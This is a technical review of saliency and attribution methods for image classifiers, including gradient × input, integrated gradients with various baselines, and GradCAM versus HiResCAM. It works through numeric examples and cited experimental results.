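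In this encoding, gradient × input had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.6 with the correct map. It gives every zero-valued pixel a score of zero, which helped here because those pixels really were irrelevant. Mamalakis and colleagues then subtracted 1 from every pixel, which made the frames 0 and the background −1, and adjusted the first-layer biases to keep the predictions the same. Gradient × input, most versions of LRP, and IG with a baseline of zeros now gave the body of each frame a score of zero and mostly highlighted its perimeter. A network trained from scratch on the shifted images gave very similar maps, so the effect does not depend on adjusting the biases by hand.

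One version of LRP avoided this problem because it applies a "flat" rule at the lowest layers, which shares a unit's score equally among the inputs connected to it, regardless of their values. The shares still add up to the unit's score, but the map is coarser. In the four-pixel model, where a single unit is connected to every pixel, the flat rule would give each pixel 0.0975, so the map would not show which one matters.

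### The dispute over the remedy

Brocki and Chung propose dropping the multiplication and using Mᵢ = Rᵢ. The thresholds inside the network stay, so the map keeps most of its denoising. They argue that a pixel's colour value has no built-in meaning for a class. One objection is that multiplying gives cleaner maps of bright objects. They reply that knowledge about the object belongs in the model, and that anyone who wants a less noisy map can process it openly afterwards.

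Ancona and colleagues had defended the product three years earlier, arguing that an explanation should usually measure contribution instead of sensitivity.

Kim and colleagues found some empirical support for multiplying the gradient by the input. They replaced the pixels that each method ranked highest with a constant, retrained a CIFAR-10 network, and measured the area under the resulting accuracy curve, where lower is better. Gradient × input scored 0.541, the raw gradient 0.557 and a random ranking 0.556. But the gap is small, and some of it may come from the images rather than the network. With CIFAR-10 pixels encoded from −1 to 1, the product tends to rank very dark and very bright pixels higher, and removing those could lower any classifier's accuracy. Smilkov and colleagues had similarly noted that a sharp edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the product even when the gradient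 has none.

In the original four-pixel model, the raw gradients sum to 1.2, while the products of gradient and input sum to 0.39, which is the score. The defenders of multiplying by the input are therefore right that the raw gradients do not add up to the score. But a brighter object raises this model's score, whereas the square detector responds to dark objects. We can imitate the detector by changing the object's weight to −0.9, adding a bias of 0.9 and making the object fully black. The score is then 1.2, with 0.3 from the other pixels, 0 from the object and 0.9 from the bias. Painting the object white would lower the score to 0.3.

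| | Raw gradient | Gradient × value measured from black | Gradient × value measured from white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three white background pixels | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Black object pixel | −0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Sum over all four pixels | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Score minus the reference image's score | – | 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3 | 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9 |

Multiplying the gradient by the input fails to highlight the dark object, as Brocki and Chung found. The raw gradient highlights it, and so does the gradient multiplied by each pixel's difference from white. This second product also gives the exact amount by which the score would fall if the object turned white. Both products satisfy completeness, so completeness is not a reason to prefer either one.

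The raw gradient has a different problem, which is that it can give a large score to a pixel where there is no object. Suppose the fourth pixel is white, so the dark object is absent. The raw gradient there is still −0.9, because a linear model has the same gradient for every image, but the gradient multiplied by the pixel's difference from white is now 0. Koenen and Wright found the same problem in a simulated regression, where the gradient and SmoothGrad both gave scores close to 1 to the variables with linear effects and so did not reflect how much each variable's actual value had changed the prediction. In a deep network the gradient varies between images, but it still measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each pixel.

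Dropping the multiplication therefore works well for locating what the network is sensitive to. It is a poor way to divide the score among the pixels, though, and choosing a different reference colour is a better fix for that.

### What the scores add up to

The phrase "add up to the output" omits this choice of reference. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* proves that, without a baseline, no method can both give zero to inputs that have no effect and produce scores that sum to the output. For example, if a model always outputs 5, no pixel has any effect, so every score should be 0, but the scores would also have to sum to 5.

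In the dark-object model, the 0.9 missing from gradient × input comes from the bias. Inside a large black square, if black is encoded as 0, every weighted sum is also zero, so a first-layer filter can respond only with its bias. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) found that on AlexNet, gradient × input plus the bias terms matched the output to within about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error.

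Srinivas and Fleuret included those bias terms in the map. A convolutional filter applies its bias at every position, so the bias's contribution can be drawn as a grid. Their method, FullGrad, adds these grids from all layers to the gradient × input map, after taking absolute values and rescaling. A black pixel can then receive a nonzero score even though its gradient × input term is zero.

Recent work mostly treats sensitivities and input-weighted attributions as answers to two different questions. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations for a simple chaotic flow. Because the equations are known, they could calculate a correct answer for each type of method. Sensitivities and input-weighted attributions were almost uncorrelated when signs counted, with correlations between −0.08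 and 0.02. They also defend low scores for inputs near zero. After normalisation, zero is the average state, and in their view a variable close to its average should get little credit for a departure from the average forecast.

This defence works poorly for photographs. An average temperature can sensibly represent "nothing unusual", but a middle-grey pixel may be part of the object in the picture, such as an owl.

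Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, lets users decide whether to multiply by the input. Its documentation page *Integrated Gradients* describes a switch for this, multiply_by_inputs, which is on by default. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every attribution method makes assumptions and asks researchers to report the reference along with the map.

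Completeness also doesn't guarantee that a map is useful. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that complete and linear methods, such as IG, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. They recommend defining the task and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. For the square detector, that could mean painting over the square and checking whether the prediction changes. The result would still depend on the paint's color, since black paint would leave the image unchanged.

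## Integrated gradients with black, white and other baselines

Integrated gradients fixes saturation, but with a black baseline it still misses dark objects, as gradient × input does. It multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, so any pixel of the baseline's colour scores zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows the effect on Inception V4, which has over 80% accuracy on ImageNet's validation set. With a black baseline, the map for "killer whale" leaves out the black parts of the whale, and the map for "goldfinch" highlights the green background.

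### Where the difference from the baseline comes from

The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) comes from the path. As α rises from 0 to 1, each pixel changes at a constant speed from its value in the baseline to its value in the image, so the speed of pixel i is xᵢ − x′ᵢ. At each point on the path, the score changes at a rate equal to the sum of every pixel's gradient times its speed, and IG credits each pixel with its own term in that sum. A black pixel on the whale has a speed of zero when the path starts from black, so it gets no credit for the rise in the score.

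*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) calls the pixel's difference from the baseline the Delta, and the factor it is multiplied by the Cumulated Gradients. With a black baseline, the Delta is the pixel's brightness, so the goldfinch's bright surroundings get more weight, just as they would with gradient × input. The network may still use those surroundings, since foliage may be real evidence for a goldfinch. The map shows only the product of the two factors, so we can't tell from it whether the surroundings stand out because they are bright or because the network relies on them.

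In the four-pixel model, with three white background pixels and one dark object pixel, the choice of baseline changes the IG scores as follows.

| Baseline | Each background pixel | Object pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| White | 0 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| Average of the black and white maps | 0.05 | −0.36 | −0.21 |
| Middle grey | 0.05 | −0.36 | −0.21 |
| Black under the background, white under the object | 0.1 | −0.81 | −0.51 |

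In a linear model, averaging the maps from a black and a white baseline gives exactly the map from a middle-grey baseline. The gradient is the same everywhere, so averaging affects only the Delta (the input minus the baseline), and the average of x and x − 1 is x − 0.5. A middle-grey object would therefore score zero. More generally, averaging the maps from any set of baselines gives the map from their average image.

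A nonlinear model can behave differently. An example is a one-pixel function that equals 1 at middle grey and falls linearly to 0 at black and at white. By completeness, the pixel's attribution equals the whole difference in output between the input and the baseline. A middle-grey pixel therefore scores 1 with a black baseline and 1 with a white one, for an average of 1, but scores 0 with a middle-grey baseline. Averaging the black and white results can therefore reveal a grey object in a deep network, but it is not guaranteed to.

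### What counts as absent

Defenders of IG reply that pixels matching the baseline should get zero attribution, because the baseline represents missing information and a method shouldn't highlight what is missing. Sturmfels and colleagues accept that this is central to the definition of a baseline, and note that the inventors of IG had acknowledged that such pixels get zero attribution.

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, defend the black image as a baseline. They compare attribution to measuring a car's speed, which requires a reference, usually the stationary road. In their view, people likewise describe a picture's content relative to an all-black image. An object detector still produces boxes and class scores for a black image, and Cui and Fan use those as the reference output rather than assuming that output is zero.

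The reply is correct about what IG computes, since a pixel that is black in both the baseline and the photograph contributes nothing to the change in score between them. But a black pixel only indicates an absence of light, and it can still be part of the whale. Sarpong and Commey call the zero baseline "often pathological" because black pixels are themselves features of an image. Cui and Fan's natural zero also depends on the pixel encoding, since the number 0 doesn't always stand for black.

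Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient has a reading of 0, which would be fatal, a baseline of zeros gives blood sugar no credit for the high-risk prediction because the reading equals the baseline. Zero here is a dangerous blood sugar level and doesn't mean that information is absent. In MNIST's images of white digits, by contrast, black does mean that there is no stroke, so a black baseline works well.

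### Baselines made from the image or from noise

The last row of the table uses what Sturmfels and colleagues call the maximum distance baseline. It sets each pixel to the end of the range further from its original value, so bright pixels start from black and dark ones from white. Every Delta is therefore at least half the range. However, the baseline is a high-contrast negative of the photograph in which the whale's outline is still visible, so the map no longer explains the prediction relative to a lack of information. The scores are also harder to compare. In the four-pixel model, 0.1 is the effect of turning a black pixel white, while −0.81 is the effect of turning a white pixel nearly black.

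Using a blurred copy of the photograph as the baseline removes detail in a way that people readily recognise as missing information. It also replaces the preference for bright pixels with a preference for edges. Suppose a row of pixels has the values 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, where the zeros are a black object, and the blur replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours. The Delta (original minus blur) is then 0, 0, ⅓, −⅓, 0, −⅓, ⅓, 0, 0. The pixels on either side of each edge can get a nonzero score, but the centre of the object can't. A wider blur would reach the centre, so the map depends on the chosen width.

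If every baseline pixel is a random value between 0 and 1, integrated gradients does not consistently miss any one colour, but some pixels will nearly match the baseline by chance. The random value falls within 0.05 of a mid-tone pixel about one time in ten, which leaves scattered near-zero scores unrelated to the network. Averaging over many noise images removes the scatter but takes more computation. It also moves the average baseline towards middle grey, with the consequence already seen in the linear model.

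The Gaussian baseline adds noise to the photograph. The Delta (input minus baseline) is the noise with its sign reversed, so apart from clipping at the ends of the pixel range, it is typically as large in dark areas as in bright ones. This removes the advantage of bright pixels. But by completeness, the averaged scores sum to the amount by which noise lowers the class score, rather than to the object's contribution. In a linear model without clipping, that amount is zero, and so is every pixel's average score. As the noise grows, clipping makes this baseline close to uniform noise.

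Two studies evaluated some of these choices against outlines people had drawn. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) used 9,684 ImageNet photographs and 141 retinal images of diabetic eye disease. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) used 3,965 ImageNet photographs and 165 retinal images, and its networks for the photographs were different from those in the first study. Both used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 1 if the scores perfectly separate pixels inside the outline from those outside, and 0.5 if they do no better than chance.

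| Baseline for IG | Photographs (Xu) | Photographs (Kapishnikov) | Retinas (Xu) | Retinas (Kapishnikov) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.710 | 0.655 | 0.828 | 0.833 |
| Black and white averaged | 0.729 | 0.667 | 0.818 | 0.824 |
| Random noise | 0.709 | 0.689 | 0.827 | 0.791 |

Adding a white baseline helped slightly on photographs and hurt slightly on retinal images in both studies. In Kapishnikov and colleagues' study, noise was the best baseline for photographs and the worst for retinal images. Xu and colleagues found almost no difference between noise and black on either type of image, but they saw noise baselines produce false features in individual maps, such as a highlighted bright spot on the optic disc that was a camera artefact. No baseline was best in every case, and the differences are small enough that a different network might reverse them.

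### Training images as baselines

Expected gradients, a method from Gabriel Erion and colleagues, uses real photographs as baselines. It draws a training image x′ at random, picks a random point α on the straight line from x′ to the input, and computes the gradient there. It then averages over many draws:

EG at pixel i = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

When integrated gradients (IG) is averaged over baselines drawn from the training images, an unknown pixel can have any of the values that occur at that position in the training data, instead of being assumed black. The scores sum to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the training images. This method needs more samples than IG for the sum to converge, because it averages over baselines as well as points on the path.

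Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) report in *Local Path Integration for Attribution* that expected gradients often overrates irrelevant background. A plausible reason is that its baselines are random photographs, whose backgrounds rarely match the input's, so every background pixel changes along the path. A black baseline, by contrast, gives a black background a Delta of zero, and a white baseline does the same for a white one. If the four-pixel model's training images average to middle grey, expected gradients gives each white background pixel 0.05, compared with 0 from a white baseline.

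The paper offers only example maps as evidence, though, and does not measure how much score the background received. Yang and colleagues did measure how well the scores identify pixels that matter to the output, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs. When they inserted the highest-scoring pixels first, expected gradients reached 0.526 on ResNet-34 and IG reached 0.489 (higher is better). Expected gradients can therefore improve on IG overall even if the method highlights too much background.

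The paper's own method draws baselines only from training images for which the network gives similar outputs. It sorts the training data into seven groups for ResNet-34 and nine for VGG-16, then takes 20 reference images from the input's group. This is meant to put the baseline and the input under the same local linear rule, so that the gradient does not change along the path. Seven groups can only roughly approximate the vast number of linear pieces in a ResNet. With this method, the insertion score rose to 0.547.

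Sarpong and Commey point out that the first part of a path from a zero baseline lies outside the training data, where nothing in training constrains the gradients. A path that starts from a real photograph also passes through unrealistic images. Its midpoint is a blend of two photographs, like a double exposure, and the network has probably not trained on many of those.

### Changing the path

Another approach still uses a path but changes its route. This would make no difference in the four-pixel model, because the gradient is the same everywhere and the attributions depend only on the path's endpoints. In a deep network the gradient varies, so the route can change each pixel's share of the total.

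Blur IG, from Xu and colleagues, starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and sharpens it gradually. If L is the image at blur level α, its score for a pixel is

Blur IG = ¼ ∫ ∂S/∂L · ∇²L dα

with the integral running from the strongest blur to none. The Laplacian ∇²L compares a pixel with its immediate surroundings and takes the place of the difference from a baseline. It is zero wherever the picture is flat, whether black, white or grey. The inside of a black object can still score, because a wide enough blur mixes in light from outside, which the sharpening then removes. Xu and colleagues say that the method eliminates the baseline as a parameter. The path still has a starting point, but the image determines it once the blur is strong enough to remove all information.

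Xu and colleagues chose blurring because it only removes structure, whereas mixing an image with noise can add new structure. As a test, they took 50 photographs from each of 100 classes and looked at the last wrong label the network gave before the path reached the image. In a tree of word meanings, the average distance between the wrong and right labels was 8.59 with Blur IG and 9.17 with IG from noise. On the outline test, Blur IG scored 0.738 for photographs and 0.831 for images of retinas, only slightly above the best IG baselines.

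An example with a carton labelled "eggnog" is more informative because it includes a check of the network's behaviour. IG and GradCAM highlighted the top of the carton, while Blur IG highlighted the printed label. The network classified similar containers without the label as "water jug", which suggests that the label was the important part.

Guided IG keeps the baseline but changes the order in which pixels move. At each step, it moves the 10% of pixels with the smallest absolute gradients among those that have not yet reached their final values. Kapishnikov and colleagues wanted the path to avoid areas with large, erratic gradients, which they had identified as one source of speckle in IG maps. A pixel that already has the baseline's colour never moves, so Guided IG gives it zero attribution, as IG does.

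With a black baseline, Guided IG raised the AUC on ImageNet photographs to 0.712, from 0.655 for IG. Kapishnikov and colleagues conclude that Guided IG performs well whatever the baseline, but their retinal results don't support this. On the retinal images, Guided IG with an unconstrained path scored 0.619 from black, 0.544 from black and white, and 0.510 from noise, which is almost chance. Forcing the path to meet IG's straight line at 20 points raised these scores to 0.863, 0.850 and 0.792, but they still varied with the baseline.

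*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* describes a method that adds the difference between baseline and image in stages, with broad structure before fine detail. With a black baseline, this can temporarily brighten black pixels. In a 2 × 2 image with three white pixels and one black, the broadest component alone would set the black pixel to about 0.45, and the second component brings it back to 0. The black pixel can therefore receive a nonzero score if the gradient changes along the way.

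### Baselines with a medical meaning

In medical images, signs of disease can be the same colour as the baseline. A collapsed lung can appear as a dark region on an X-ray, and some swallowing disorders appear as missing pressure in a map of the oesophagus. A black baseline then suppresses the pixels that a doctor would want to see. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a healthy version of the same patient's image as the baseline.

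They generated these healthy versions in two ways. In the first, they used a variational autoencoder and adjusted the compressed form of the image until the classifier classified the decoded image as healthy with 99% confidence. In the second, they added noise to the image and used a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, to steer it towards the healthy class without using the classifier. They then ran ordinary IG from each baseline on 80 pressure maps, 263 chest X-rays and 277 brain scans in which experts had marked the diseased region. The table gives the share of the total attribution that fell outside the marked region.

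| Baseline | Oesophageal pressure | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (zeros) | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| White (ones) | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Blurred | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Uniform noise | 92% | 94% | 82% |
| 50 training images (expected gradients) | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| Healthy version, diffusion | 75% | 85% | 60% |
| Healthy version, autoencoder | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The healthy versions did best on all three data sets, though on chest X-rays the blurred baseline was about as good. Even so, at least 60% of the attribution fell outside the marked region.

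The results for the black and white baselines partly follow the colour of the disease. Brain tumours are mostly bright in these scans, and black did much better than white. Collapsed lungs are dark, and white did slightly better. The pressure maps don't fit the pattern, because black did better there even though low values can indicate disease. On the brain scans, expected gradients put 75% of the attribution outside the tumour, compared with 65% for black, which is consistent with the claim that it overrates the background. On the other two data sets it did no worse than black.

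The blind spot is useful when the baseline is a healthy version of the scan. If the two differ only in the diseased pixels, every other pixel has a Delta of zero and must score zero. Geiger and colleagues prove this for a perfect healthy version, and prove that the possible error in the map shrinks as the baseline approaches that version. They tested this by adding artificial tumours to healthy brain scans, so they knew the exact healthy version. The maps gradually got worse as they moved the baseline from that version towards black.

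This also means that the comparison favours healthy baselines. The generated images differed from the originals 1.7 to 5.4 times as much per pixel inside the marked region as outside, so this difference alone pushes attribution into the region, whatever the classifier uses. But it isn't the whole explanation, because when Geiger and colleagues used the plain difference between the two images as the map, 87% to 97% of it fell outside the region. The gradients therefore also helped concentrate attribution inside the region. Images of other healthy patients were also poorer baselines than a healthy version of the same patient's image.

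*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (Vu, Vo and colleagues, 2025) takes baselines from the opposite class in digital pathology. Its classifiers divide a tissue slide into patches and convert each patch into a list of learned features. A list of zeros has no obvious meaning, and the average of the data set is biased towards the most common class. For a slide with a tumour, Vu and colleagues therefore sampled baseline patches from 30 tumour-free slides. Their method also replaces the class score with the squared distance between the network's outputs for the slide and for the baseline.

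The scores measure how quickly a classifier reaches the right answer as the patches ranked highest by each method replace patches from the opposite class. On slides of breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, with one of the classifiers, the new method scored 0.950 and IG scored 0.891. Both used the same baseline, so the baseline can't explain the gain. The raw gradient, which needs no baseline, scored 0.893. Across all the cancer types and both classifiers, IG with the opposite-class baseline stayed within 0.01 of the raw gradient. These results give no evidence that choosing baselines from the opposite class improved IG, though the idea is sensible.

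### Why human annotations cannot settle the choice

Most of these comparisons rate a map higher when it agrees with an outline that a person drew around the object or disease, but the network may have relied on other parts of the image. Sturmfels and colleagues created an example by altering MNIST so that the brightness of the top left corner encoded the digit, then training a network that was more than 99% accurate. Removing the corner patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. Expected gradients highlighted the corner. A simple edge detector, which ignores the network, outlined the digit and looked much more convincing, so comparing the maps with a person's outline of the digit would have favoured the wrong one.

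Geiger and colleagues had the same difficulty with real scans. They took the map from the black baseline and deleted everything outside the experts' outline, which made it perfect by the annotation measure. If the outline had contained what the classifier used, replacing the map's top pixels should have lowered the classifier's confidence quickly. It did not do so reliably on any of the three data sets. Either the classifiers also used other parts of the image, or the replaced pixels affected them by looking unnatural, and the researchers could not tell which from this experiment.

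Tests that remove pixels instead of consulting annotators must replace those pixels with something, and the replacement is another choice of baseline. When Sturmfels and colleagues removed top-scoring pixels from 1,000 photographs, baselines of training images and of uniform noise did well overall. The blurred baseline did especially well when they removed pixels by blurring them. Vu and colleagues likewise use patches from the opposite class both as their baseline and to replace removed pixels in their test.

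The right map depends on whether someone wants to know about brightness, colour or shape, as a photograph of a baboon in Xu and colleagues' paper shows. IG from a black baseline emphasises the light parts of the animal. IG from a greyscale copy of the photograph, which differs from the original only in colour, picks out the pink face and bottom. Blur IG brings out the overall shape of the head and limbs. Comparing the three maps with an outline of the baboon could rank them, but it would not reveal which of these properties someone wanted to know about.

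## GradCAM highlights in image regions the network cannot use

GradCAM needs no baseline, but it gives each activation map a single weight for the whole image. It can therefore highlight a region where a filter responds strongly, even if the later layers don't use that response.

### One weight for a whole activation map

Suppose a network's last convolutional layer has one filter, with a 2 × 2 activation map. The upper half of the photograph is dim and produces an activation of 0.2 in each top cell. The lower half is bright and produces 1.0 in each bottom cell. A linear layer then computes the class score, using a weight of 1 for each top cell and 0 for each bottom cell. The score is 0.4, and the lower half has no effect on it.

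GradCAM first computes the gradient of the score with respect to each cell, which is 1 for the top cells and 0 for the bottom cells. It averages these four gradients to get 0.5, then multiplies the whole activation map by 0.5.

| | Activation | Gradient | GradCAM | Activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each top cell | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Each bottom cell | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sum over four cells | 2.4 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

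The gradient showed that the lower half is irrelevant, but averaging removed this information. The GradCAM map is five times as strong in the lower half, which the network does not use, as in the upper half, because the activation there is five times as large.

Averaging can also hide a change of sign. If the bottom weights were −0.2, each bottom cell would lower the score by 0.2. The average gradient would still be positive, at 0.4, so GradCAM would give each top cell 0.08 and each bottom cell 0.4, even though the bottom cells are evidence against the class.

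Real networks have hundreds of filters, and errors from different filters might cancel when GradCAM adds up their maps. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) investigates this with a theorem about untrained networks and an experiment on a trained one. "CAM" stands for class activation map, the family of methods that includes GradCAM.

### A theorem about random weights

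The theorem concerns a small network for greyscale images with pixels from 0 to 1. It has one convolutional layer with V filters and no biases, followed by a ReLU and max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small block. A single linear layer turns the pooled maps into a class score. Taimeskhanov and colleagues set the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the pooled maps to zero, so the lower half of the image can't affect the score, apart from a narrow strip where filters overlap the boundary. They draw all the other weights independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ.

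If there are more than 20 filters, the expected GradCAM score at any cell satisfies

E[GradCAM at (i, j)] ≥ (V − 20)/√V · √(h′w′/16π) · τ²/(hw) · ‖m‖

Here h × w is the size of the activation maps before pooling, and h′ × w′ is their size after it. The patch m is the piece of the image beneath the cell, and its norm ‖m‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The bound is the same in both halves of the image, and the only factor that varies from cell to cell is ‖m‖.

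For 3 × 3 patches of a uniform colour, the norms are easy to calculate:

| Patch | Norm | Lower bound relative to white |
|---|---|---|
| White (1.0) | 3 | 1 |
| Dark grey (0.1) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Black (0) | 0 | 0 |

A checkerboard patch with five white and four black pixels has a norm of about 2.24. The blank white patch therefore has a higher bound than the checkerboard, although it contains no detail.

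In this model, a patch's expected score is proportional to its norm, so brighter patches score higher on average. A lower bound alone would not prove this, since the true value could lie anywhere above it. Before the ReLU, a filter's response to a patch is normally distributed with a standard deviation of τ‖m‖, so doubling the norm scales the whole distribution by two. The random weights in the linear layer do not depend on the image. This argument works for any number of filters. The 20 in the theorem comes from an inequality used in the proof and is not a threshold at which the behaviour begins.

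For uniform patches we can go further and drop the averaging over random networks. If sₖ is the sum of the nine weights in filter k, its activation on a patch of brightness v is v · ReLU(sₖ). GradCAM then gives

GradCAM at a uniform patch = v · ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · ReLU(sₖ))

Everything after v depends only on the network, so within any one network of this kind, a white patch scores exactly ten times as much as a patch at 0.1, unless both score zero. Both score zero in about half of random draws, because the weights αₖ are as likely to be negative as positive. The expected score is positive only because GradCAM's final ReLU sets negative results to zero.

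Taimeskhanov and colleagues write about "activity" in a patch and do not discuss brightness. The idea that GradCAM should highlight bright, blank regions is inferred from their formula and applies to networks with random weights. Training can change the result completely. For example, a filter that detects vertical edges might have weights of −1, 0 and 1 in each row, which sum to zero, so it gives no response to a uniform patch of any brightness. Biases also break the proportionality.

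The result also depends on the pixel encoding. If white were 0 and black −1, the black patch would have a norm of 3 and the white patch a norm of 0. Re-encoding leaves GradCAM unchanged only if biases compensate for the shift, and the network in the theorem has no biases.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues give two reasons for studying untrained networks with one linear layer. Other researchers have shown that networks often stay close to their initial weights during training, and a single linear layer has been the dominant design since ResNet. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a ResNet averages each activation map before the linear layer. Every position therefore has the same weight, and nobody could switch off the lower half in the way the theorem requires. Taimeskhanov and colleagues leave the extension to ResNets for future work.

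### A trained network that cannot use the bottom of the image

To test whether the problem persists after training, Taimeskhanov and colleagues built a version of VGG16 that can't use the bottom of its input. They removed the last pooling layer, which left activation maps of 14 × 14 cells, and permanently set the next layer's weights for the bottom nine rows to zero. Some pixels in the part of the image corresponding to those nine rows still affect the score, because the filters feeding the upper five rows also cover some of that area. The bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, have no effect on the score.

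The network, trained on ImageNet, placed the correct label among its top five predictions for 87.0% of validation photographs, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the mask. The drop in accuracy is small, probably because most ImageNet photographs show the object near the centre.

They then made two sets of 100 images, with one image for each of 100 animal classes:

- STACK-MIX joins the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another photograph of the same class.
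- STACK-GEN consists of pictures made with the image generator DALL·E 3, showing one animal stacked on another of the same kind. The researchers cropped each picture so that one animal was mostly in the unseen zone.

Each map's value is the square root of the sum of squared scores in the unseen zone, divided by the same quantity for the whole map and multiplied by 100. A correct map would get 0, and a map with the same score everywhere would get 49. The value is not a percentage of the total score. A map with a value of 22.7 has about 5% of its squared scores in the unseen zone. The Opti-CAM result comes from the 2025 version of the paper, *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*.

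| Method | What sets the weight of an activation map | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | average gradient | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 |
| XGradCAM | average gradient, counting strongly activated cells more | 23.8 ± 9.0 | 22.8 ± 9.0 |
| GradCAM++ | positive gradients, adjusted by higher derivatives | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 28.5 ± 7.9 |
| ScoreCAM | change in score when the activation map masks the image | 19.9 ± 10.3 | 18.5 ± 10.6 |
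| AblationCAM | drop in score when the activation map is removed | 21.0 ± 9.9 | 20.8 ± 9.6 |
| Opti-CAM | numerical optimisation | 32.7 ± 7.9 | 32.0 ± 7.8 |
| EigenCAM | principal component of the activations | 51.7 ± 19.7 | 55.8 ± 21.6 |
| HiResCAM | no single weight: uses the gradient at each cell | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

ScoreCAM and AblationCAM use no gradients, yet they did about as badly as GradCAM. The error therefore comes from applying one weight to a filter's whole activation map, however that weight is computed. AblationCAM, for instance, correctly measures how much the score falls without a filter, but then attributes that drop to every place where the filter was active.

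EigenCAM did worst, placing more weight in the region the network cannot use than a uniform map would. The method, from *Eigen-CAM* (2020), builds its map from the directions in which the activations vary most. The map doesn't depend on what later layers do with the activations, so masking those layers can't affect it.

These images are a hard case for the methods because each one deliberately puts an animal of the predicted class in the unseen zone. The network uses the same filters across the whole image, so a filter that learned to detect fur in the upper part also responds to fur in that zone. A plain floor might have produced lower numbers. However, the measure is lenient in that it counts only the bottom 54 pixel rows. GradCAM may also have highlighted cells higher up whose outgoing weights were zero, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not count those as errors because the pixels beneath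 them could still affect the score by another route.

The experiment shows that activations can highlight a region that has no effect on the prediction. It did not vary brightness, so it does not show that they highlight bright regions more than dark ones.

### Multiplying cell by cell

HiResCAM is the last column of the 2 × 2 example. It skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same cell:

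HiResCAM at position (i, j) = Σₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ · ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The top cells get 0.2 each and the bottom cells get 0, and the four values add up to the score. In the masked VGG16, the gradient is zero at every masked cell, so the 0.0 in the table follows from the formula.

In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) proved that, for networks with one linear layer after the last convolutional layer, HiResCAM shows exactly how much each position contributes to the class score, excluding the final bias. The guarantee does not extend to networks with several fully connected layers or to maps from earlier layers. If the network averages its activation maps before the linear layer, as ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets do, HiResCAM and GradCAM are identical once rescaled.

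HiResCAM can still give a bright region a high score when its gradient is small. Suppose one cell has an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0.1, while another has an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.9. Their scores are 0.5 and 0.45, so the first cell ranks higher although the class score is nine times as sensitive to the second. In a network without biases, the first cell could have the larger activation only because its region of the image is ten times as bright. The same reversal occurs in the four-pixel model, with pixels in place of activations. Applied to pixels, HiResCAM would be gradient × input.

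The first cell does contribute more to the score, so this isn't an error like highlighting an unseen region. But HiResCAM measures contributions relative to zero activation, so a filter that raises a class score by not responding adds nothing to the map.

Draelos and Carin compared GradCAM and HiResCAM on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with outlined objects. They used versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the averaging step, so that the two methods' maps could differ. GradCAM's maps differed from the true contributions for all 20 object classes. HiResCAM's distance from the true contributions was always 0, but this follows from the proof, so it isn't independent evidence.

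Draelos and Carin's other results show how easily people could prefer the wrong map. For the ResNet, GradCAM's average overlap with the object outlines was 31.8%, against 29.1% for HiResCAM. They also had five crowd workers judge each of 250 pairs of maps. For most classes, the workers more often described GradCAM's highlight as bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. GradCAM's highlight extended beyond the regions the network used, and the extra area often happened to cover more of the object.

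The spreading looked worse in chest CT scans. For two lung abnormalities, GradCAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs in the same scan with the same network. A doctor shown only the GradCAM map might conclude that the network had learned to detect lung abnormalities from the heart and body wall.

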